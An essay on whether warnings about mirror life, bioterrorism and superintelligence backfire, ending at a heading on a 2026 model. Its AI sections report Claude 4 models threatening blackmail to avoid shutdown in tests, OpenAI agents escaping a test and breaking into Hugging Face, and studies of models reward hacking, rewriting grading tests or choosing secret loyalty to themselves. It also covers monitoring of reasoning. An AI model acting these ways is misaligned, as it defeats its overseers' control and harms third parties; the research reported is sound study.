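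The group was less concerned about malicious people for the time being, because success within a decade would require a large team, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies, on the scale of the Human Genome Project. A terrorist could do little with the idea alone, but a warning could stop respectable laboratories from doing most of the work a terrorist would need. The group accepted that more people would notice the option, because it hoped to make the means much harder to obtain.

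This also explains how Relman could oppose publication in 2012 and support it in 2024. He had thought that someone could soon misuse the bird flu results, whereas nobody could use the mirror-life report to build anything for years. Mirror life would also appeal to few people who wanted to survive, because its effects, like those of Szilard's cobalt bomb, would reach whoever released it. But two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that an extremist group trying to cause as much harm as possible might still want it.

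Adamala and her co-authors wrote that once someone had built a mirror bacterium with safety features, removing them would be comparatively straightforward. Publicity therefore helps only if restrictions are in place before anyone can build one. The group said in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away, but related science has since advanced. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, researchers at the University of Minnesota announced in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The work did not involve mirror life, but building a mirror cell would require similar skills.

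Some of the publicity also went further than the argument required. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said she could "draw you a list of things that need to happen", implying that no unforeseeable breakthrough was needed. This made the danger credible to funders, but it would also have encouraged anyone wondering whether a long project was worth starting.

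Regulators face a similar difficulty, because they can't decide which research steps to control without knowing which ones lead to mirror life. A team at the RAND Corporation is mapping those steps. According to *Mirror life research trajectories*, the team plans to work with other organisations to minimise information hazards, which presumably means keeping some of the map private.

### What institutions did, and what critics said

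Scientists responded quickly. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. The two writers in Think Global Health reported that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped, though they would not have been told about any secret work.

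Institutions took longer, and most of them offered advice or declined to pay:

| Date | Organisation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Listed mirror biology among topics with a risk of misuse |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder | Refused to fund work towards mirror organisms |
| By early 2026 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
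| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | Called for international safeguards well before mirror life is possible |
| July 2026 | United States government | Banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms |

The American decision has the most force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds mirror organisms, in a footnote, to the dangerous experiments that federal money may not support. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to another footnote, stopping all American research of this kind would require further legislation. The Straits Times reported after a conference in Singapore in late September that no binding global ban exists.

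The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. In Singapore the Harvard geneticist George Church, a co-author of the warning, suggested screening orders for materials, encouraging whistleblowers and imprisoning offenders, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). More contentiously, he also suggested psychological assessments for researchers in the field. The conference's recommendations are due within months.

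Critics mostly object to the urgency and to how far the restrictions might spread. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie far beyond present science. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) wrote of an urgent need to bridge the two sides' views. The sharpest practical disagreement is over mirror ribosomes, artificial versions of the structures that cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop research at that point because she thinks the remaining path to a mirror organism would be fairly short. Zhu wants to build them because they could produce drugs more efficiently than chemists can, and thinks a large gap would remain between a ribosome and a living cell.

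Others doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, put mirror life at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity. Some scientists point out that some sugars on cell surfaces already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Researchers can't fully test the prediction that mirror organisms would evade immune systems without making one, but they could safely test parts of it by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that scientists should do this next. He wants to know whether the fear is justified, but is also disappointed that major scientific bodies have not yet imposed a moratorium on trying to create mirror life.

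These doubts weaken the case for restricting useful chemistry more than they weaken the case for the warning. Even if the chance of disaster is small, a mirror organism would have few benefits, since chemists can make mirror drugs without it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes in *More tedium to call out* that two prominent defenders of risky virus research, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, concluded in June 2026 that mirror organisms fail their test for acceptable experiments.

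Private briefings alone might have persuaded the National Science Foundation, and a handful of funders had paid for most of the work. But briefings would probably not have reached every laboratory in China and the United States that might have had the same idea, and the wider scientific community could not have checked the reasoning. Still, the fate of the 1992 and 2010 warnings suggests that publicity alone isn't enough. The 2024 warning came from people who had wanted to create mirror life and from immunologists who could explain the danger to them. Internazionale reports that no industry or army yet has a stake in mirror life, which gave them an advantage that the test-ban campaigners lacked.

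### Public opinion and policy on AI

Polls have repeatedly found more Americans worried about AI than excited about it, but they don't show how much of the worry comes from experts' warnings. People also worry after using chatbots, losing work or watching films, and those who tell pollsters they are worried may not be thinking of extinction.

Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that campaigners should say plainly what they fear. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he objects to colleagues who talk about job losses or terrorists with chatbots because these seem more respectable. He argues that listeners notice when campaigners press a concern that isn't their main one, and that a law against deepfakes would do nothing to stop superintelligence. He recalls dinners at which campaigners cautiously raised AI-assisted terrorism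 and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity within a few years. These stories are useful evidence that politicians can bear to hear the message, but weaker evidence that most of them agree, because people who accept an invitation to dinner with Soares are probably more interested than average.

Soares's plain speaking has also led people who don't share his conclusion to take his warnings seriously. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, remained sceptical that AI would cause human extinction, but wrote that the book's proposals for safeguards deserved serious consideration. Such attention is still far from legislation, and Soares admits that the officials who agree with him can't solve the problem unless many more join them, both in the United States and in other countries.

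A few government decisions trace back to warnings about catastrophe. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted it that October in a speech announcing a government institute to test advanced models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests them. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It covers, for example, an incident in which AI helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No such incident had happened, so legislators must have been acting on predictions. They acted cautiously, a year after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill.

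The influence of warnings on company decisions is harder to trace. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Outside pressure may have contributed, but its founders had worried about AI for years and may have needed no persuading. So far, the warnings about AI have led to more model testing and disclosure than restraint, in contrast with the nuclear test ban.

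### Money for the wrong threat

After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million a year to more than $5 billion by the middle of the decade. The letters themselves caused much of the increase, but the warnings of the 1990s had prepared officials to see the deaths as the start of something much larger.

Leitenberg, who blamed exaggerated warnings for attracting al-Qaeda to biological weapons, also thought they had led the government to prepare for the "wrong contingency" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment). Malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS were killing five million people a year, and he considered a natural flu pandemic much more likely than a large attack. Some of the alarm rested on poor assumptions. In a 2001 exercise simulating a smallpox attack, planners assumed that each patient would infect ten others, though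 the historical average was three.

In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists made a similar complaint in an open letter to the head of the National Institutes of Health, organised by Richard Ebright, the Rutgers critic of the flu experiments. The signatories compared the number of research grants before and after 2001. Grants for work on six bacteria that officials feared as weapons had risen from 33 to 497, while grants for other disease-causing bacteria had fallen from 627 to 457. Officials replied that Congress had provided new money for biodefence and would not have given it to ordinary microbiology. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the other grants fell, unless scientists had moved to where the funding was.

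The spending was not all wasted, even if Leitenberg is right about the threat. The government had supported a safer smallpox vaccine because it feared terrorists, and in 2022 health workers used it against a natural outbreak of mpox, a related disease. Funding defences that work against many germs is less risky than funding a cure for one feared weapon.

Public alarm can also fade before the danger has been dealt with. In December 2002 the American government planned to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox, but fewer than 40,000 volunteered. Many knew that the vaccine had side effects and that nobody had smallpox. The historian Paul Boyer found a steeper decline in alarm after the nuclear test ban. In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1964 only 16% did. Both superpowers were still testing bombs, but they did so underground,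 so fallout no longer contaminated milk.

### Who sent the anthrax letters

The biodefence boom also gave more people access to dangerous germs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2007 that the country's laboratories of the highest safety level had increased from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. It found no agency responsible for knowing how many high-security laboratories existed. By 2008, about 15,000 people had approval to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins.

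The FBI's account of the anthrax letters makes this growth look especially unwise, because it identifies the attacker as a biodefence scientist. Investigators spent years on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist who won a settlement worth $5.8 million. They then turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. It relied on a genetic match between the letters and a flask in his care, his unexplained late nights in the laboratory before the mailings, and what it regarded as attempts to mislead investigators.

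The department also suggested that Ivins carried out the attacks to save his vaccine programme, which was in trouble in 2001. The attacks did revive it. If that is right, he used anthrax to create a warning and did not need an earlier one to give him the idea. The government responded much as he would have wished.

No jury heard the evidence, and parts of it are disputed. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed with the equipment he had. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with his flask being the source but could not prove it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. More than 100 people had access to the flask or to material from it, so the case against Ivins himself depends on the FBI having correctly ruled out the others.

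Ivins's guilt is more doubtful than the origin of the anthrax. The academy's panel agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which American defence scientists had used for years and shared with other laboratories. This suggests that the sender, whether or not it was Ivins, had access to professional research and was not one of the foreign terrorists whom officials had warned about.

The risk of an insider attack grows with the number of people approved to do the work. If each had a one in a million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, a figure invented for illustration, 3,000 people would produce one attack about every 333 years, and 15,000 would produce one about every 67. Defensive research would have to prevent enough harm to outweigh this added risk, which better vetting could reduce. Psychiatrists who reviewed Ivins's records at a court's invitation reported in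 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the army could have found this out. Church's suggestion of psychological assessments for scientists whose work is close to mirror life is contentious, but it addresses a weakness that the army had overlooked.

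## Whether warnings about superintelligence hastened it

Fear of biological attacks led to thousands more people working in laboratories that held dangerous germs. Fear of superintelligence may have had a similar side effect, because several people who took the danger seriously later founded or financed the companies now closest to building it. Governments also heard that the technology would be decisive, which gave them a reason to want to acquire it before their rivals.

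### How the warnings reached DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a small research institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, but within a few years he came to see it as a threat to everyone's life. The investor Peter Thiel became one of the institute's main donors.

The journalist Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, writes that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010, few investors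 took seriously its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

Thiel also talked with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress, and in Hagey's account those conversations helped lead to OpenAI, which Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in December 2015. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get money when the subject was far from respectable, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

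Yudkowsky was one of Altman's harshest critics, so Altman had a motive to make him share the responsibility. But the remark fits what Altman wrote before he had a company to defend, when he already believed the warning and treated it as a reason to take part. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk, in an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

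Other founders reasoned similarly. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, described the pattern to Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible rival to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Each attempt to create a safer company therefore added another competitor. According to a summary from Wharton, the business school, the technology reporter Cade Metz suspects that ambition, ego and a desire for influence also underlie these leaders' belief that they alone can build AI safely.

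Yudkowsky's warnings are hard to separate from his early enthusiasm. To explain why superintelligence could kill everyone, he had to argue that machines could become far more capable than people, and an investor could accept that argument but reject the conclusion. Thiel seems to have done so. In a September 2025 talk, quoted from recordings in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science and named Yudkowsky as an example. Yudkowsky's influence resembles Bostrom's attention hazard, since the idea of thinking machines was decades old and he helped persuade people with money to take it seriously.

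### Whether the companies would have appeared anyway

DeepMind's founders had other reasons to build AI. According to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's biography, Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein. Legg has traced his interest partly to a 1999 book by Ray Kurzweil, an optimist who predicted thinking machines from the steady fall in the price of computing.

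Large companies would also have invested in AI without hearing from Yudkowsky. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using a neural network that ran on graphics chips designed for video games. Google, which already had a neural-network group, bought their company the next year. In 2017 Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. Once neural networks could sort photographs and translate text, companies had a commercial reason to make them larger.

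The warnings therefore probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Thiel's money may have decided whether an unfashionable company could start in 2010, but by 2015 many other investors would have been interested. OpenAI's founding may have made a bigger difference. As Metz points out, Google had the transformer, Hinton and DeepMind, and still let a competitor overtake it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and others then hurried to release their own chatbots. If nobody had founded OpenAI out of fear of Google, the public race might have begun later, but a different start-up might have begun it within a few months, so any estimate of the delay is a guess.

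Defenders of the warnings reply that a slower field would not necessarily have been safer. Its leaders might never have thought about losing control of AI, and few researchers would have studied how to prevent it. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Many of them came to the subject through Yudkowsky, Bostrom or people those two had influenced.

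A hypothetical example shows how strong this reply could be. Suppose that without warnings, 50 safety researchers would have had 30 years to prepare for superintelligence, for a total of 1,500 years of work. If warnings raised their number to 400 but brought superintelligence forward by ten years, they would have 20 years to prepare, for a total of 8,000 years of work. The warnings would reduce the total only if they cut the time left to less than 3.75 years.

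Counting years of work may make the warnings look better than they were, because some preparations, such as negotiating a treaty, take a long time however many people work on them. Safety research can also speed up AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom were worried about losing control of AI, published a way to train systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT.

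Having more researchers has also not yet solved the problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems act as people intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought that no company could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

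OpenAI recently paused some of its development after its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company whose staff had never heard warnings about superintelligence might have continued development, though embarrassment and legal risk could also explain the pause.

### One belief, two policies

Governments took up superintelligence later than the companies did, and many of the warnings they heard were about power as well as safety. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks ran the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt had been Google's chief executive and Wang ran a company that supplied data for training AI. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state,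 so its rivals would stop it from gaining that control. They expected the rivals to spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centres.

The three called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expected it to discourage any government from rushing to build superintelligence, and they opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a congressional commission had recommended a few months earlier. But they also wanted the United States to compete hard, for instance by making more AI chips at home. Within months of publication, Wang moved to Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory.

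The commission and the strategy's authors agreed that advanced AI could be decisive, but drew different conclusions about a crash programme. A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Two governments each choose whether to race or pause. Losing the race costs a government 100 units, and an AI catastrophe costs it C units. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pause, 10% if only one races and 15% if both race. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of losing. If only one races, it wins. The expected cost to one government is then:

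| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 + 0.02C | 100 + 0.10C |
| Race | 0.10C | 50 + 0.15C |

Whatever its rival does, each government does better by racing if C is below 625 and by pausing if C is above 1,000. Between those values, each does best by copying the other, so a pause could last if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

Warning that AI could kill everyone raises C and favours a pause, but warning that the winner will rule the world raises the harm from losing and favours a race. If the harm from losing were 300 units rather than 100, the two thresholds would triple, to 1,875 and 3,000. A campaigner who gives both warnings may therefore leave a government's choice unchanged.

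American officials in 2026 mostly talked about the consequences of losing the AI race to China. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported him saying that even missile defences wouldn't matter if China pulled away, and that the United States could not pause because China would not. That month he told a congressional committee that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

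Bessent's remarks seemed aimed partly at the many Americans who objected to data centres near their homes. He also distrusted companies that asked for rules. He told the committee that large AI laboratories must not capture their regulators, and he called for more open models, which anyone can download. Officials who suspect that a company is using a warning to keep out competitors may respond by spreading the technology more widely.

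President Trump accepted that AI was powerful, but not that it was very dangerous. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw leadership in AI as central to competition with China, and that he and his allies dismissed safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. In the calculation, they thought losing to China would be very bad and gave C a low value.

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down but also urged democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible" and to deny it advanced chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* observed that Amodei and Trump disagreed about slowing down but agreed about staying ahead of China. China's government paid attention to the call to stay ahead of it. Its commerce ministry criticised the essay,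 and Stan (2026) summed up its reaction in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Some Chinese commentators made Bessent's argument with the countries reversed. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China would never let any country dominate AI and was therefore pushing to lead. This resembles the Soviet case, in which reports of a rival's programme gave officials a reason to expand their own.

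But the belief that superintelligence would be decisive also led the two governments to talk. In November Bessent announced that they had set up a dialogue on the subject. They would exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* adds that the talks covered human oversight of critical decisions. Neither government promised to slow down, but exchanging test methods would give each a better idea of what the other has, which is a first step towards verifying a pause.

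Bessent's claim that China would not pause is also less certain than he made it sound. Mallaby spent eight days in China and met leading academics and company heads who were worried about AI systems acting against people's wishes. He thinks American officials are wrong to assume that discussing limits is pointless. His hosts may have told a foreign visitor what he wanted to hear, but American officials can't find out unless they raise the subject themselves.

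### Sceptics of the race

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames people who warned that AGI was near for much of this rivalry. In his view they gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute in which Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted angrily and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' claims had made Hegseth more eager for the technology.

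Marcus is right to say only that the hype was "perhaps in part" the reason. A defence department would want software that can search intelligence reports or write code even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Companies also have their own reasons to describe their products as world-changing. And by 2026 officials could judge the technology from its results. On the day of Bessent's speech, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

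Such results also undermine Marcus's claim that the warnings greatly oversold the technology. In 2025 he had written that language models struggled with reasoning and lost at chess to a 1970s games console. If the warnings were largely right about the speed of progress, they gave governments information they needed, even if some officials drew a dangerous conclusion from it. His point about incentives still holds, because even an accurate description of a powerful technology can make people want it.

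The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that belief in the race to superintelligence does damage even if superintelligence is remote, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had removed restrictions from a large number of AI agents to do well on a hacking test. Newport compares this to sending experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest.

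Newport is too confident that superintelligence is far away, but his argument about carelessness doesn't depend on this. He bases his account of what motivated OpenAI's staff on conversations with people connected to the companies, and the argument depends on that account. He admits that a planned share sale could also have pressured OpenAI to get a good result. An ordinary software company might have taken the same risk for money.

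Belief in superintelligence has also made some people more careful. Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands how much is at stake. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September rather than contribute to what he regarded as a race between his company and OpenAI. Both appear to have believed much the same about the technology as the colleagues who kept racing, but they differed over whether holding back would help if other companies carried on, a question that also divides governments.

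### Whether AI systems learn to misbehave from warnings

AI companies train language models on internet text, including forum posts, research papers and novels about AI that deceives or kills people. A model might learn from these that AI behaves this way. Any resulting harm would come from the model's own conduct rather than from misuse, because no person would be causing it deliberately.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, which is far fewer than a leading commercial model has. One was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented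 documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The invented documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks, so the textbook scenarios are a better test of whether a lesson carried over to new situations.

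| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made the models choose better, which supports the worry about warnings. However, a model that chose at random would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text was closer to that than to always choosing badly. Adding stories of bad behaviour had no effect on the textbook scenarios. The filter removed fiction, news and research alike, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from warnings. The largest change by far came from adding good examples, which can be done without anyone withholding warnings.

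Before releasing a model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this with their models. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still did better than the one trained on ordinary text, choosing badly 9% of the time compared with 34%. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour may learn more easily to avoid it.

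The case for silence had begun a year earlier, in January 2025, with an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without doing what was intended. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. They raised the most capable model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents that described Claude as never cheating lowered it to 3.5%. Soon afterwards, a forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, cited this work and warned that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong might make those failures more likely.

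The experiment is a weak basis for such general advice. Its documents, about 150 million tokens in total, described the model by name as cheating, whereas a typical public warning is about what some future AI might do. One of the models did not cheat more after training on the documents. Realistic further training also removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as rewriting the test that graded the model's code, though small increases in milder misbehaviour sometimes remained.

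In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers at OpenAI repeated the test on a larger model, using documents from Tice and colleagues. They gave one copy of the model 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another copy 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third copy neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies differed in the expected order, but by less than in that study.

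The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, the two copies trained on texts about AI behaved about equally well on most measures, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on accounts of bad behaviour did best. When the models carried out tasks on their own, all three had similar average scores. These results fit the suggestion that training on accounts of failures may help a model avoid them. The models had no safety training, so it is uncertain how a finished product would respond.

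Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily override what a model has read. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who followed a charter of fairness rules rather than maximising profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of these examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

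If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, a few thousand gloomy forum posts probably don't determine how a finished model behaves. But stories about good AI, the proposed remedy, can't be relied on either, and a model may keep repeating principles it no longer acts on.

### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has nevertheless blamed internet text for the behaviour of its Claude 4 models in 2025 tests, where they sometimes threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. The company later wrote on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

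The research behind this statement is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company's safety training covered conversations but hardly any situations where Claude acted on its own, so in a dramatic scenario the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI characters behave, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

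A remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced this kind of misbehaviour almost to zero without any stories about AI, using a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. If science fiction is to blame, today's researchers would achieve little by keeping quiet, because novels and films about murderous machines go back a century.

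Stories can affect a model's behaviour even if they aren't about AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. The models' assistant took on traits from the characters who most resembled it. In one case the helpful characters talked about bees and the dismissive ones about crows, and the assistant talked about bees. Anyone trying to protect models from bad examples would therefore have to consider much of literature, as well as writing about AI.

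### The answer to calls for silence

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that people should avoid discussing AI dangers in case models learn from the discussion. In *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, they argue that someone on the internet will always say what a developer would prefer a model not to read, so a design that becomes dangerous when people criticise it is a bad design. They also think an AI clever enough to be a serious threat could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve its goals if someone switches it off. If so, silence would leave the danger in place and prevent people from responding to it.

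They give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In 2025 one version called itself "MechaHitler", and a later version adopted the name after reading posts about the incident. xAI said the later version had found the posts by searching the web, so the case isn't evidence about training. But it supports their argument about design, because xAI could correct the chatbot but couldn't have stopped people from joking about it.

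Their argument is strongest for a true superintelligence. For the models of 2026, which can't work everything out from first principles, the experiments don't rule out a small effect from what people write. But a writer who stays silent deprives the public of the whole warning while removing only a tiny part of what a model reads. The developer can filter the text or add better examples without anyone else keeping quiet. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about good behaviour during only the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, but lowered scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

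Filtering has its own risks. A researcher commenting on a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that removing discussion of AI would make models better behaved at first, but could cause less direct kinds of misalignment. A model that has never read about deception by AI may not recognise it, just as a student who has never heard of plagiarism may plagiarise without realising it.

Developers would do better to filter specific details out of training data than general warnings. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. Developers could remove these accounts from the training data but leave them online, where other researchers could still read and criticise them. A model that can search the web might find them anyway, so the most sensitive details of a monitoring system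 may need to stay private.

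## What companies tell attackers when they announce a dangerous AI model

Many public warnings about AI come from the companies that make it, often when they announce a new model. Potential attackers read the same announcements as customers, investors and regulators, so a claim that impresses those readers may also tempt attackers to misuse the model.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs in a matching style. The company published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, monitoring for misuse between releases.

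Headlines in February called the model too dangerous to release, and many AI researchers objected. Some suspected a publicity stunt because OpenAI had shown the model to journalists but had not let other scientists examine it. Others argued that the method was well known and that any group with enough money could repeat it. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, proved them right by releasing their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

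The fear had some basis. That autumn a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to write about 1,000 comments for a public consultation on health policy in Idaho, and volunteers could not reliably tell them from comments by people. Weiss wanted to expose the consultation's weakness and withdrew the comments, but someone else could have left them in. Even so, when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

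OpenAI had also searched public internet forums for people planning misuse. In its 2019 report on the release, it said it had found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people involved had little technical understanding, and OpenAI believed that news coverage had prompted their discussion, which declined after February. This is unusually direct evidence that publicity made people with bad intentions notice a technology, and that they did no more than discuss it. However, it covers only what people wrote in public, where a government would not have discussed plans for a propaganda campaign. The link to news coverage was also OpenAI's own judgement.

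### Claude Mythos in 2026

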